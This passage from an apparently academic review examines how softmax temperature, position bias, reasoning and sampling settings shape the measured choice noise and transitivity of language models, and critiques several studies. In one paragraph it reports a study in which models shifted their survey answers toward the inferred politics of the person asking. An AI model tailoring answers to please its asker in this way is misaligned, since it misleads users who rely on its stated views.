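Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that softmax at temperature τ gives exactly the same probabilities over the whole vocabulary as adding an independent Gumbel error, multiplied by τ, to every logit and taking the token with the highest total. The proof extends the earlier derivation for two options.

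In experiments with people, researchers have to infer both the utilities and the noise from choices. If a language model's parameters are public, researchers can read its logits and calculate the exact choice probability from a single run. Buchanan and Foster did this for seven models, but for five proprietary models they mostly had to estimate the probabilities from 20 to 50 answers per question.

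We cannot use those estimates to separate the effects of the model from those of its settings unless we know the temperature. If the logits equal utilities multiplied by a constant κ, then κ and the temperature τ affect choice probabilities only through the ratio κ/τ. Doubling the temperature therefore has the same effect as halving κ.

### What the formula rules out

For a single pair of options, the logit formula can fit any choice probability p strictly between 0 and 1, with a logit gap of ln(p/(1 − p)) at temperature 1. A probability of 73 per cent, for example, corresponds to a gap of about 1, whether it came from softmax, a constant tremble or random preferences. The formula can be tested only when it has to fit several menus, wordings or temperatures at once.

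Suppose x's logit is 1 higher than y's in one prompt, and y's is 1 higher than z's in another. If each option had a fixed utility, x's logit would be 2 higher than z's in a third prompt, and the model would choose x over z 88 per cent of the time at temperature 1. But the model calculates new logits for every prompt, and softmax doesn't require the third gap to be 2, or even positive. Buchanan and Foster make the same point about transitivity. Each token has a single logit within a prompt, so the ranking there is always transitive, and only comparisons across prompts can reveal a cycle.

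Rewording a question is another test, because fixed utilities should produce the same gap under both wordings. Changing the temperature is less informative. Doubling it should halve the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), but that result would confirm only that the sampling software works as described. It would provide no evidence that the logits reflect stable preferences.

### Verdicts that survive a change of temperature

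When a model answers directly with one token, some tests of its choices have the same result at every temperature above zero. Temperature τ divides every logit gap g(x,y) by τ, where g(x,y) is the logit of x minus the logit of y in the prompt that offers both. This changes neither the signs of the gaps nor their order. Weak stochastic transitivity depends only on the signs, because P(x,y) is at least one half exactly when g(x,y) is zero or more. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires g(x,z) to be at least as large as both g(x,y) and g(y,z), which depends only on the order.

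At temperature zero, if x beats y, y beats z and x beats z, all three choice probabilities become 1, so any violation of the strong form disappears.

The triangle inequality depends on the sizes of the probabilities, so its verdict can change. Suppose that at temperature 1, P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both 0.99 and P(x,z) is 0.60. Then

0.99 + 0.99 − 0.60 = 1.38

which is above the limit of 1. At temperature 10, the same logits give probabilities of 0.613, 0.613 and 0.510, and the total falls to 0.72. A high enough temperature brings every probability close to one half and every total close to one half as well, so any set of logits will eventually pass.

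Few services allow a temperature of 10, but the verdict can also change within the usual range. Suppose a model at temperature 1 chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each 60 per cent of the time. The table shows how this mild majority cycle changes as the temperature falls.

| Temperature | Chance of each majority choice | P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.08 |
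| 0.1 | 98% | 1.95 |

A mixture of transitive orderings could produce these choices at temperature 1, but not below about 0.58. Near zero, the model follows the same cycle almost every time. An analyst using the triangle inequality would therefore call the same model transitive or intransitive depending on the temperature, while one using weak stochastic transitivity would find a violation at every temperature.

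Temperature also affects some tests of the common-ratio effect but not others. Echenique and Tserenjigmid's strict test checks only whether the majority choice changes between the two problems, so temperature cannot affect it. Temperature can change the result under McGranaghan and colleagues' condition, which requires the safer option's share in the second problem to be at least half its share in the first. With logit gaps of 2 and −0.5 in favour of the safer option, the shares are 88 and 38 per cent at temperature 1, so the condition fails. At temperature 2 they are 73 and 44 per cent, so it holds.

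These results all concern exact probabilities. An experimenter who can only sample answers also has to allow for sampling error, which takes more answers at high temperatures. A standard test needs about 195 answers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 60 per cent majority. Halving the temperature would increase that majority to 69 per cent and reduce the number of answers needed to about 50.

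A vocabulary often contains several tokens for the same label, such as "A" with and without a space before it, and Buchanan and Foster add their probabilities together. The combined log-odds then no longer scale exactly with temperature. If two tokens for A each have a logit of 2 and the only token for B has a logit of 2.5, the model chooses A 55 per cent of the time at temperature 1 but only 42 per cent at 0.5. The majority choice can therefore change with temperature, but only when the labels have similar probabilities. Reading the logit of a single token for each label avoids the problem.

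Some answers may be neither A nor B. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to other tokens. Discarding those answers does not change the odds of A against B, because those odds depend only on the logits of A and B.

### Models that reason before answering

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The final token still follows softmax, but its logits depend on the reasoning text, which the software has also sampled token by token. The overall choice probability is an average over all the texts that the model might write:

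P(x,y) = the sum, over all texts r, of P(r) × P(x is the answer after r)

Each term contains a logit, but an average of logits generally does not respond to temperature as a single logit would.

Suppose a model has to choose between $3,000 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. At temperature 1, its reasoning opens with the appeal of certainty 30 per cent of the time, the risk of getting nothing 30 per cent of the time, and the gamble's higher expected value 40 per cent of the time. For simplicity, assume that a single token determines the opening and that the opening determines the answer. The model chooses the $3,000 if it opens with certainty or risk, and the gamble if it opens with expected value.

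The table compares this model with one that answers directly and has the same choice probability at temperature 1.

| Temperature | Chance of the sure sum, direct answer | Chance of the sure sum, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 10% |

Lowering the temperature makes the direct answer more consistent. In the reasoning model, it favours the most common opening of the reasoning, which leads to the answer that was less common at the higher temperature. This changes the majority choice, so when a model reasons before answering, even weak stochastic transitivity can hold at one temperature and fail at another.

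A low temperature also may not remove the variation. Suppose the three openings had probabilities of 33, 33 and 34 per cent. At temperature 0.1, the model would still choose the sure sum about 60 per cent of the time, because the openings' logits are almost equal and dividing them by 0.1 separates them only a little. A long reasoning text can contain many such near-ties, and any of them may change the argument that follows. By the time the model reaches its answer, the text may have made one option nearly certain, so the noise in the final token has little effect.

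A mixture of reasoning texts resembles a random preference model, but the mixture can change from one question to the next because the options in the prompt affect what the language model writes. For example, a question with a sure sum may produce more arguments about certainty than a question without one. The choice probabilities may therefore violate the triangle inequality.

Buchanan and Foster restrict their result to single-token answers and leave open whether the preferences they measure would persist if the model deliberated before answering.

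### Truncated sampling

Software often discards unlikely tokens before drawing the next token. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Buchanan and Foster set p to 1, which keeps the whole vocabulary, because any truncation breaks the exact match with the logit model.

Truncation can make a model look more consistent than its logits imply. If A has probability 0.95 and B has 0.05, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 produces A every time. Truncation can also hide violations of strong stochastic transitivity, such as probabilities of 0.98 for x over y, 0.97 for y over z and 0.95 for x over z. The same top-p setting raises all three to 1, and the violation disappears. An experimenter who reports the temperature but not the truncation setting therefore leaves out part of the noise model.

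### Variation at temperature zero

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the same prompt can still produce different answers. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that online services process many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the calculations. An identical batch may give an identical result, but users do not control which other requests arrive at the same time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that these tiny differences can change which token scores highest when the top two scores are close.

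*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment that ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, first alone and then in four kinds of batch. Three of the batches reproduced the original answer, but in a batch of eight identical prompts the answer differed from the 58th token onwards. Batching alone can therefore change an answer, though one prompt is not enough to tell how often this happens.

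A changed token matters more when a long text follows it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that numerical nondeterminism is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of reasoning. A near-tie between two tokens in the reasoning can therefore change the final answer, even if the probabilities of the possible final answers are not close.

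Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, express this leftover variation as an equivalent temperature. They put 200 questions to OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano 100 times each at temperature zero and recorded how often the most common answer to each question appeared. They then looked for the temperature at which a small model on a stable local system varied by a similar amount. That temperature was 0.05 for one reference model and 0.10 for another, averaging 0.075. Using 30 questions per model, they estimated 0.065 for gemini-2.0-flash, 0.015 for grok-3-mini and zero for claude-sonnet-4, which repeated every answer exactly.

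These figures describe answers of up to 32 tokens, which have many chances to diverge. In a direct choice at a temperature of 0.075, the model would pick the weaker option only about once in 600,000 tries if the logit gap were 1, but about 21 per cent of the time if the gap were 0.1. Rounding errors, unlike softmax noise, are limited in size, so they should never reverse a clear preference. The equivalent temperature is therefore a useful summary of how much the text varies, but a poor guide to individual choice probabilities.

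Some services do not apply the temperature an experimenter requests. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that Microsoft's documentation lists temperature as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models on its Azure service. Setting a temperature in a direct request to OpenAI returns an error, but the same request succeeds through OpenRouter, an intermediary that connects users to many models. According to DeepSeek's documentation, the setting has no effect on its reasoning model. A study can therefore report a temperature of zero when the model was sampled as usual.

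### Measurements at different temperatures

The effect of temperature depends on the size of the logit gaps. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, gave models multiple-choice general-knowledge questions and asked each question ten times. The table shows the share of questions that a model answered the same way at least nine times.

| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
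|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |

The steep fall for the smallest models is roughly what softmax implies when logit gaps are modest. If a model chose between two options with a logit gap of 1, it would give the same answer in at least nine of ten runs on 96 per cent of questions at temperature 0.3, but on only 20 per cent at temperature 1. The larger models must have had much wider gaps on most questions. However, the questions tested had correct answers, and a model may have narrower gaps when it chooses between two reasonable gambles.

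The effect of temperature also differs between models in other tasks. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), raising the temperature from 0 to 1.5 lowered the consistency of Mistral Large from 0.973 to 0.828 in one demonstration and from 0.911 to 0.611 in another, while OpenAI's GPT models changed little. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) asked six models to pick a random number from 1 to 5. With a Spanish prompt, temperature clearly affected Gemini 2.0's picks but made almost no difference to the other models' picks. Logit gaps can therefore be wide even when a model is asked for a random choice, and the model may repeat an answer it has no reason to prefer.

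Opinion questions can also produce very stable answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models 500 survey questions in three ways: with no information about the person asking, with an introduction from a progressive Democrat, and with an introduction from a conservative Republican. They ran each combination of model, question and introduction four times at temperature 1 and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its distance from the answers of Democratic-leaning Americans. The median standard deviation across the four runs was zero, because most combinations gave the same letter every time, and the mean was 0.021.

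The prompt's wording affected the answers far more than sampling did. Introducing the asker as a conservative Republican moved answers by about 0.15 on average, while the mean standard deviation between runs with that introduction was 0.034. An experimenter who measured noise only by repeating the same prompt would miss most of this variation.

Törnberg and Schimmel also ran the questions once at temperature zero. All six models still moved further in response to the Republican introduction than to the Democratic one, and the difference was close to the original estimate. Two of the six, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models that may have ignored the temperature setting, so the comparison is more informative for the other four.

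In *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed*, Helzner (2026) tested the effect of temperature on choices more directly. GPT-4o read descriptions of insurance claims, wrote a short assessment of each, and chose one to send for investigation. Helzner presented each of 100 problems in three orders and ran the whole set at five temperatures from 0 to 1.5. Helzner then used a logit model to estimate the sensitivity α, which measures how strongly choices favour the option with the highest fitted expected utility.

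For GPT-4o, sensitivity fell by about 31 per unit of temperature (90 per cent interval 8 to 66). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the same task at temperatures from 0 to 1, the estimated fall was 3.6, with an interval from a fall of 54 to a rise of 39. *2×2 Factorial Synthesis* (2026) adds a second task, with gambles whose probabilities were partly unknown. Sensitivity again fell clearly for GPT-4o, by 48 per unit. The estimated fall for Claude was 19, which was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

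GPT-4o's sensitivity does not decline according to the simple softmax rule. If temperature affected only the final token and the fitted utilities were correct, sensitivity would be inversely proportional to temperature, falling by more than half between 0.3 and 0.7, but Helzner's estimates at those two temperatures were almost the same. One likely reason is that temperature also changed the written assessments the model used to choose. Another is that α reflects errors in the fitted utilities as well as sampling noise. This would also explain why Claude's estimate at temperature zero was about 74, when with a correct utility function and no noise it would be unbounded.

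The evidence that the two models differ is weaker than the contrast suggests. The estimated probability that sensitivity falls faster for GPT-4o than for Claude is only about 0.8 on each task. Claude's temperatures also covered a narrower range, and the same temperature setting may not produce the same amount of randomness in both models.

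## Which model fits the choices of language models

Softmax determines how a language model turns the logits for one prompt into an answer, but not how the logits for different prompts relate. Those logits might follow a single scale of values, several scales that apply at different times, or no scale at all. Researchers have tested this by asking many models to choose between pairs of options. Their conclusions seem to conflict, largely because they combined the answers in different ways.

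### Whether one scale of values is enough

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted a single scale to the choices of 23 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked each model which of two it would prefer. The model had to reply with one letter. They asked most questions ten times at temperature 1, with the options in both orders, and averaged the results.

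Their model gives every outcome x a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and draws the utilities independently from normal distributions:

P(x,y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

This model would be the probit version of the Fechner model if its variances were equal. It is more flexible because some outcomes can be noisier than others.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for more capable models, and cycles became rarer. For the largest models, cycles made up less than 1 per cent of sampled triples, compared with 25 per cent for random answers. These results are good evidence of a stable ranking, but we can infer little about the noise from them. Mazeika and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the option that the model chose more often had the higher fitted utility. A constant-tremble model with the same ranking would make the same predictions.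 Many of the outcomes also differ so much in value that even a noisy chooser would seldom produce a cycle.

Buchanan and Foster measured which option language models favoured and how strongly they favoured it. Twelve models, none of which reasoned before answering, chose between pairs of investment portfolios with different average returns and standard deviations. If a logit model with fixed utilities is right, the logit gap between the two answers should grow in proportion to the difference in utility. Buchanan and Foster tested this on the seven models with public parameters, defining a portfolio's utility as its average return minus a penalty for its average squared return. Differences in this utility explained 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the gaps.

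A constant tremble predicts gaps of the same size for every pair, however unequal the portfolios. Buchanan and Foster found that the gaps changed smoothly as they moved a portfolio step by step from clearly worse to clearly better. The logits are exact, so the unexplained 2 to 11 per cent is not sampling error. Either the utility function is slightly wrong or something else in the prompt affects the choice.

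Precision varied widely between models. If position had no effect and one portfolio were worth one unit more than the other, Gemma 4 31B would choose the more valuable one 81 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B only 51 per cent.

### Position and irrelevant options

Position has a large effect when the options are equally good. When Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models two identical portfolios, nine gave one of the two labels more than 95 per cent of the probability on average, and GPT-4o gave one label more than 99 per cent. A Fechner model predicts 50 per cent for each label.

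One way to extend the model is to add a constant b to the logit of whichever option comes first. If x is better than y by d on the logit scale, then

P(x,y) = F(d + b) when x comes first

P(x,y) = F(d − b) when x comes second

With d = 1 and b = 5, the model chooses x 99.8 per cent of the time when x is listed first and 2 per cent of the time when it is listed second. The average over both orders is 51 per cent, which looks like near-indifference with a lot of noise. But if an experimenter repeated either question unchanged, the answer would rarely change.

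Mazeika and colleagues also found that on close pairs, models sometimes chose the same letter, A or B, whichever order the options came in. Averaging over the two orders improved their predictions. They interpret the repeated letter as a way to express indifference when the question does not allow it. The results for identical portfolios fit that interpretation, since there is no reason to prefer either one.

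The effects of irrelevant options are harder for these models to explain. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both others in return and risk. Luce's formula with fixed utilities implies that the odds between the original two stay the same. Random preferences imply this too, because no ordering that respects dominance ranks the third portfolio first. A constant tremble allows the odds to change by a factor of at most 1.5, because random answers spread over three options instead of two.

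The actual changes were often much larger. Buchanan and Foster use an index that equals 1 if the odds stay the same and falls towards zero as they change. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.920, equivalent to a change of about 17 per cent in the odds. Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.122, equivalent to a factor of about 15. Five of the seven models with public parameters averaged less than 0.8, the lowest value that a constant tremble can produce. The ranking of the original two portfolios was more stable than the strength of the preference. So the logit model can describe choices from one type of menu well, but it needs different utilities or a different precision when the menu changes.

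### Mixtures of transitive orderings

Song and colleagues tested whether a model's choices could come from a mixture of transitive orderings. They used ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and five sets of five gambles, three of them from Tversky's 1969 article. They described the gambles in six formats and ran every question with ten random seeds in both orders, which produced 60,000 single-token answers. The published list of seeds contains one number twice, so there may have been only nine distinct runs. They pooled the two orders, which gave 20 answers per model for each pair in each format.

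Song and colleagues calculated two Bayes factors for every combination of model, gamble set and format. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. One factor compared weak stochastic transitivity with a hypothesis that allowed any choice probabilities, and the other compared a mixture of orderings with that same hypothesis. They counted a factor below 0.316 as substantial evidence against transitivity. Only 11 of the 600 factors were that low, 10 of them for the mixture. All 11 came from versions with chat or instruction training, 7 of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. In most cases, the mixture had the higher of the two factors.

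That last result is weaker than it looks, because a more restrictive hypothesis can reach a higher Bayes factor. In this type of test, the factor is the share of plausible choice probabilities that satisfy the condition once the data are taken into account, divided by the share that satisfied it before. Song and colleagues report that, for five options, about 12 per cent of all possible choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and 5 per cent satisfy the mixture condition. The factors therefore cannot exceed about 8 for weak stochastic transitivity and 20 for the mixture condition.

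Suppose a language model picks each gamble in 10 of the 20 answers for every pair. Its factor would be about 19 for the mixture but only about 1 for weak stochastic transitivity. A model that guessed would come close to this pattern, and a model that always picked the first gamble would match it exactly, because each gamble comes first in half of the pooled answers. The choices of the base versions of Llama, which had no chat training, consistently favoured the mixture. These models may have had varying preferences, but guessing or position bias would produce the same result.

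Wasson and colleagues avoided sampling error by reading the probabilities of the first token. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning switched off. Each question asked which of two wrongs was worse. The two wrongs violated different moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. The seven principles made 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues used six sets of examples, from more to less severe, and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 choice sets for each model and 60 in total.

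In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices followed a single ordering. In 8 of these, the model followed that ordering at least 90 per cent of the time on every pair. Only 13 sets fitted any mixture of orderings.

| Model | Sets that fit one ordering | Sets that fit any mixture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
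| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

By chance, the majority choices would follow an ordering in only about one set in 416, but they did so in 36 of the 60 sets. All 13 sets that fitted a mixture were among these 36, so random preferences explained none of the 24 sets with a majority cycle, where they could have been most useful.

However, some of the 36 orderings reflect position more than moral values. On the first set of examples, Grok ranked liberty first and loyalty last in one presentation. In the other, its ranking was reversed except for one adjacent pair. Grok had favoured the same position in 20 of the 21 pairs, regardless of which wrong was there. Gemini and Llama 4 each did the same on the fifth set of examples. Wasson and colleagues' test counts all six of these choice sets as transitive.

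### A strict test and its dependence on temperature

The mixture test is strict because the probabilities are exact. If a model chooses x over y and y over z 99 per cent of the time, and x over z 95 per cent of the time, the triangle inequality gives

0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 = 1.03

This is above the limit of 1, so the model fails. An experimenter with 20 answers per pair could not distinguish these probabilities from ones that pass. Two of GPT-5.2's choice sets failed the mixture test even though its answers agreed with one ordering at least 90 per cent of the time on every pair. Wasson and colleagues allowed only for computer rounding error, so a trivial violation counts as much as a large one.

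The counts also depend on temperature, which was 1. If changing it simply rescales the logits and there are no exact ties, the 60 choice sets would give these results:

| Temperature | One ordering | One ordering, at least 90% of the time | Any mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 1 | 36 | 8 | 13 |
| Very high | 36 | 0 | 60 |

At a temperature near zero, a model with a majority ordering follows it every time, which satisfies the mixture condition, and a model with a majority cycle follows the cycle every time, which violates it. At a very high temperature, all 60 sets would pass because the answers would be almost random. The count of 13 therefore describes these models at temperature 1 and does not show that they are less coherent than models that pass at some other setting.

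### Counting the orderings in one model

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that many models switch between several coherent rankings. They tested seven open-weight models, the largest with 35 billion parameters, on four sets of 50 items. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person to sacrifice in a car accident, the larger of two American cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. They presented every pair in four wordings and both orders, used random letters as labels, and ran each model at its default temperature.

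They first tested strong stochastic transitivity by measuring, for sets of three items, how far P(x,z) fell below the larger of P(x,y) and P(y,z). They then compared the average shortfall with the average in choices simulated from a single scale with identical noise. The real shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every combination of model and task.

The simulation uses each item's average success against the other items in place of its utility. This approximation works best when utilities are close together, so it may account for a very small excess. For Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, the excess was statistically significant but only 0.02 percentage points. Others are much harder to dismiss, such as the excess of about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas.

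Chawla and colleagues then repeated the test separately for each wording and order, and every combination they report still failed. This rules out differences between wordings as the cause, but it allows position to produce violations, because one item in each pair now always comes first. Suppose x is better than y by 1 on the logit scale, y is better than z by 1.5, and the first option gains 1. If z always comes before x, and x before y, then

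P(x,y) = F(1 + 1) = 88%

P(y,z) = F(1.5 − 1) = 62%

P(x,z) = F(2.5 − 1) = 82%

This violates strong stochastic transitivity, since 82 is less than 88, although the model has one fixed scale and constant noise.

The pooled data do not have this problem, because the average of F(d + b) and F(d − b) still increases with d, so choices with a constant position effect still fit an ordinary Fechner model once the two orders are averaged. But the pooled data combine four wordings, which may produce different rankings. A test that fixed the wording and averaged over the two orders would avoid both problems. Chawla and colleagues describe how to average over orders, but they tabulate the controlled results for one order at a time.

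A failure of strong stochastic transitivity also does not refute the model of Mazeika and colleagues, because that model gives each outcome its own variance, and unequal variances can violate the strong form. Chawla and colleagues treat the model as if the noise were identical for every outcome. Unequal variances cannot produce a majority cycle, but Chawla and colleagues found one in the choices of GPT-OSS 20B, which usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. If that cycle also appears within a single wording of the question, it is evidence against both models.

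To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five scales:

P(x,y) = the sum over scales k of πₖ[αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ)F(θₖ(x) − θₖ(y))]

Here πₖ is the probability of using scale k, θₖ(x) is the value of x on it, and F is the logistic function. With probability αₖ, the model answers at random. The formula combines all three sources of noise: a change of preference, an error in comparison and a tremble.

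They summarise each fit by an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), where πₖ is the weight on scale k. This number is 1 if one scale has all the weight and 2 if two scales share it equally. When they fitted the mixture to people's answers to the moral dilemmas, the weights were 59, 26 and 15 per cent, which gives an effective number of about 2.6. Those answers came from many people, so the scales may represent differences between people rather than changes within one person.

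For language models, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.00 to 4.89. DeepSeek-R1 14B had the highest number, on the moral dilemmas, while one ordering was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices on the same task. Several orderings also appeared on factual questions. One of DeepSeek-R1's orderings placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest American city, third among the 50 cities, and its most common ordering placed Denver forty-first. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the plural values they see in the moral choices.

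In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the effective number was 1.00, meaning the mixture reduced to a single scale. All eight failed the test of strong stochastic transitivity within a fixed wording and order. A single scale with logistic noise and trembles always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so in these cases the mixture did not explain the violations that had motivated it. Position effects might explain them.

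The better argument for the mixture is how well it predicts answers it was not fitted to. Chawla and colleagues left out all answers to a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the mixture to the rest, and predicted the missing answers. They did the same with a single logit scale and with a single scale plus trembles. The mixture matched or beat both in most cases, with its largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. It gained little or nothing on jokes, even though the fitted mixtures had more than one ordering for five of the seven language models. Some of the extra orderings may therefore not reflect how the models choose. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors shared between items could look like several orderings.

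### How pooling explains much of the disagreement

The results are easier to compare in terms of which answers each study combined.

| Study | Answers combined | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Both orders | Cycles among three options | Below 1% for the largest models |
| Buchanan and Foster | Both orders | Cycles among three options | 0 to 4% for eleven models, 14% for Claude 4.5 Haiku |
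| Song and colleagues | Both orders | Any mixture | 10 of 300 fail |
| Wasson and colleagues | None | Any mixture | 47 of 60 fail |
| Wasson and colleagues | Both orders and all examples | Any mixture | 1 of 5 fails |
| Chawla and colleagues | Both orders and four wordings | Strong transitivity | Nearly all fail |

Buchanan and Foster found near-perfect transitivity, and cycles were also rare in Wasson and colleagues' data, even though 24 choice sets contained at least one. The two results use different units. Buchanan and Foster score three portfolios at a time, while Wasson and colleagues fail a whole set of seven principles if any of its 35 triples contains a cycle. Wasson and colleagues' detailed results list 39 cycles among 2,100 triples, or 1.9 per cent. If each triple independently had a 1.9 per cent chance of a cycle, about half of all sets of 35 triples would contain at least one.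 The two studies' rates are not strictly comparable, because Buchanan and Foster count only triples in which the first two choices imply the third, and they remove position effects first.

The conflict over mixtures is more serious, because Chawla and colleagues' model is a special case of the general mixture that Wasson and colleagues usually rejected. A logit model is equivalent to a probability distribution over orderings, and answering at random is equivalent to drawing every ordering with equal probability. A mixture of such distributions is also a distribution over orderings, so any choice probabilities from Chawla and colleagues' formula must pass the test for the general mixture.

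The two studies pooled answers differently, which explains most of the conflict between their results. Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to counts pooled across all four wordings, both orders and many random labels. Wasson and colleagues tested each presentation separately, but when they averaged all 12 choice sets for each model, four of the five models passed, including Gemini, which had failed all 12 separate tests. If every choice set fits a mixture, their average must fit one too, because an average of distributions over orderings is itself a distribution over orderings. The average can also fit when the separate sets don't, since averaging tends to move choice probabilities closer to one half, where the mixture condition is easy to satisfy.

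The different orderings that Chawla and colleagues found may therefore come partly from the different wordings of their prompts. Two of the four wordings told the model to play a role, such as a professional comedian judging jokes. If a model ranked jokes one way as a comedian and another way without a role, the fit would show two orderings, even though the model's ranking would be predictable from the prompt rather than drawn at random. Repeating the mixture fit for one wording at a time would test this, but Chawla and colleagues repeated only the transitivity test that way.

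The two studies also differ in how they test a mixture. Chawla and colleagues test whether it predicts better than a single scale, which it can do without fitting exactly. Wasson and colleagues test for an exact fit, which a model can miss by a hundredth of a percentage point.

### Risky choices with and without reasoning

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared reasoning models with conversational ones on choices between gambles. They tested 20 models on variations of three pairs of gambles, presented as gains or losses and in both orders. Some questions stated the probabilities, and others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs instead. They asked each question ten times at temperature 1 and gave the same choices to 360 people.

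The reasoning models behaved much like someone who always takes the higher expected payoff. For GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation with that rule ranged from 0.86 to 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, it was below 0.5, and for people it was 0.14, probably because the gambles focused on situations where people are known to depart from the rule. Reversing the order of the gambles hardly affected the reasoning models but often changed the conversational models' answers. When Ge and colleagues replaced stated probabilities with past payoffs, the conversational models moved much further from the rule than the reasoning models did.

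These differences matter for noise models because a position effect can look like noise when answers are averaged across option orders. A reasoning model that ignores position may seem much less noisy than a conversational model, even if each model always gives the same answer to an unchanged question.

Ge and colleagues also fitted two versions of prospect theory to the choices. Both have one parameter for attitude to risk, one for distortion of probabilities, and at least one for precision, which is how consistently choices follow the fitted values. The standard version includes a parameter for loss aversion, the extra weight people give to losses. If every outcome is a loss, doubling that weight has the same effect on choice probabilities as doubling the precision, so the two parameters cannot be estimated separately from such choices. Ge and colleagues therefore preferred the version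 with one precision for gains and another for losses.

Such fits can reveal little about the form of the noise when a language model hardly ever varies its answers, because a tremble, a Fechner model and random preferences then make almost the same predictions. If the language model gives the same answer in all ten runs of every question, and the fitted utilities rank every pair correctly, a higher precision always improves the fit, so the estimate rises to the upper limit set by the researchers, which was 1,000 in this case. Ten runs are also too few to rule out variation, since a language model that chooses one gamble 95 per cent of the time will give ten identical answers 60 per cent of the time.

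Chawla and colleagues' results suggest that models' choices can still vary a good deal after reasoning when the questions are less mathematical. DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo 3 7B Think all write out reasoning before they answer, and 11 of their 12 fits needed more than one ordering. This would be expected if different reasoning texts led to different orderings. But Qwen 2.5 14B, which answers directly, needed several orderings on all four tasks, so reasoning is not the only possible cause.

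### The missing comparison

None of these studies fits constant tremble, Fechner and random preference models to the same choices. Mazeika and colleagues fit one noise model, and Buchanan and Foster estimate only a logit. Song and colleagues test general conditions that several noise models can satisfy, as do Wasson and colleagues.

Chawla and colleagues come closest, comparing a single logit scale, a single scale with trembles, and a mixture. But all three versions include logistic noise. The comparison leaves out a version with only trembles and one in which the model draws an ordering and then follows it without error. So when the mixture predicts better, it is unclear whether changing preferences could replace errors in comparison or only supplement them.

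Dominated options would help to separate these explanations, as they did in Loomes and Sugden's experiment with people. Buchanan and Foster offered the language models many pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. After they averaged over the two orders, every language model favoured the better portfolio in every such pair. But their index records only which portfolio the model was more likely to choose. The probability of choosing the worse one would be more informative, because the three noise models make different predictions about it. For the seven language models with public parameters, the logits that Buchanan and Foster recorded already give these probabilities.

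## Whether a fitted noise model means anything for a language model

Even if someone ran the missing comparison and found that one noise model best predicted a language model's choices, it would still be unclear what the result meant. When a Fechner model fits a person's choices, economists usually infer that the person has stable values and compares them imprecisely. There are three main objections to drawing the same conclusion about a language model.

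### Noise that an operator can set

An operator can change a language model's reversal rate from almost zero to almost one half by adjusting the temperature, so it seems odd to call that rate a trait of the model.

One reply is that temperature only rescales the logits, and the unscaled logits do belong to the model. If a model answers with a single token and we know the temperature, we can multiply the observed log-odds by the temperature to recover the difference between the unscaled logits.

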